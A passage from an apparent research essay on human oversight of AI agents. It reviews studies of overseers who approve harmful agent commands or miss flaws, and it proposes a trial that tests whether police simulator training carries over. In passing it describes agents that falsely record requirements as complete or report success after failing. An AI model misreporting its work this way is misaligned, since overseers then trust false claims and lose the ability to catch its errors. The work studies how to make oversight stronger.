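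The improvement came entirely from two fewer wrong vetoes. The number of commission errors didn't change, and participants were more confident when they made them. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when the record was wrong, so participants could mistake the agent's claim for an independent check. In the second of the three studies, which compared other displays, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. Participants in the last study gave that reason less often. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had followed it.

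Overseers may also see only what the agent looks at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people on websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as consent boxes ticked in advance. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight. Participants avoided ten of the manipulations more often when overseeing than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. With pre-ticked boxes, 33% avoided the trap when working alone and 80% did when overseeing.

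Operator may deserve some of the credit for this apparent success, because it avoided certain traps without help. The overseers watched recordings and could skip a task whenever the agent did something unexpected. Skipping counted as avoiding the trap and carried no penalty, so they could have scored well by vetoing anything odd. They also noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Some admitted that they had looked only at the product the agent chose. False marks on luggage X-rays seem to have a similar effect when they draw a screener's attention away from a knife.

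### Warnings and guidance

None of these studies tested a training course for agent overseers. The closest one tested guidance for people checking an AI's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions each, on surgery, law and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an AI model's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also got a list of points to investigate, written by the same model.

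The guided group got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%. The model was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer without any research would have done as well as either group. Participants did no better than this even though they had been warned, paid and given plenty of time. Both groups also grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. The lists may have been poor, since experts often judged fewer than half of the points on a list helpful. Everyone received the warning, so the experiment can't show what effect it had.

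In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half of them the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. This group did better than the other half when the model's preferred answer was wrong, though its overall accuracy didn't improve significantly more. An agent could similarly be made to argue against its own request ("this command would also delete the backups"), but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a direct test.

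### Which parts of the skill might carry over

Learning to stop a prepared response is the part of police training least relevant to this job, because a permission request stays on the screen. Habitual clicking is a problem for overseers, as the fall from 17% to 5% suggests, but a short delay before the "approve" button becomes active might interrupt the habit with less effort than a course. Inhibition exercises transferred poorly even to a simple shooting task, so there is little reason to expect them to help with software.

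The habit of seeking disconfirming evidence has a better chance of carrying over. The Chicago course taught officers to ask what else they could be missing, and it affected their work on patrol. An agent's overseer could ask the same question about a command or a finished report. But the programmers' results suggest that the question isn't enough. In 23 of the 71 tasks with silent flaws, people made extra checks that were too general to test any particular risk, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. A police course could teach someone to doubt the billing code, but it wouldn't teach them which specific checks to run, such as trying a refund.

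Practice with a dispatcher's false reports might make people warier of what they are told in general, including by machines. Warnings are meant to do the same, but people who were warned still missed errors in several experiments. The Berlin results suggest that practice protects mainly against the type of error that people practised on. An agent's errors include doing more than the user asked, guessing a missing fact and reporting success when it has failed. A trainee who has met only false reports of guns has practised on none of these, so any transfer would probably be slight.

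Skill at recognising threat cues should hardly transfer, because knowing to watch a suspect's hands doesn't help someone read a command. The idea behind gaze training may still be worth borrowing, since experts in any field know where to look first. For a command, that might be the files it would change or the place it would send data. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 32% said they check which file a request names, so there is room for training. It is unknown whether such training would reduce commission errors.

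A use-of-force simulator therefore looks like a poor place to train an agent's overseer, but its realistic cases, deliberate errors, immediate feedback and separate scores for each kind of mistake would be useful in that training. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and a trial could prove it wrong.

### A trial of transfer

The trial would recruit people who can read code well enough to recognise a dangerous command, and randomly assign them to three groups of equal skill. One group would spend a day in a use-of-force simulator, responding to true and false reports of weapons. Another would spend a day overseeing a coding agent that makes deliberate errors, with feedback after each decision. The third would get no training until the trial was over. Everyone would receive the same written warning and introduction to the software, so neither could explain a difference between the groups.

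A week later, each person would supervise an agent in a sealed copy of a software project and answer about 100 permission requests. Most would be routine, but the researchers would replace a few with harmful commands. They would change only the text on the screen, so approving one would do nothing. They would also include safe requests that look alarming, such as a large deletion that the user had asked for, because a group that had only become more suspicious would reject those too. At the end, participants would review the finished work, which would contain a silent flaw.

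The main measure would be whether a person approved one particular harmful command, placed after at least 50 ordinary requests. Suppose that 20% of the untrained group approve it and that training cuts this to 5%, roughly the fall that Manzey and colleagues found with spacecraft diagnoses. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

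n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 73

The number of participants needed depends on how hard the harmful command is to spot, so a small pilot study should come first. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved the command, and detecting a fall from there to 71% would take about 114 people per group. Showing each person more harmful commands would help less than it seems, because someone who misses one is likely to miss others.

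Three months later, everyone would take a second test with new cases. Half of the harmful requests would be of a type the agent-training group had practised on, and the other half of a type nobody had seen, which would show how specific the learning was. The researchers would have to withhold the results of the first test until then, or the feedback would train the untrained group too. If a fifth of the participants dropped out before the second test, the trial would need to start with about 92 people per group, or 276 in all.

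Comparing the simulator group with the untrained group would show whether the skill carries over. The agent-training group would show what the same day of training could achieve if people spent it practising the actual job. If the simulator group approved fewer harmful commands but also rejected many more safe commands that looked alarming, the police training would have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling harmful commands from safe ones.
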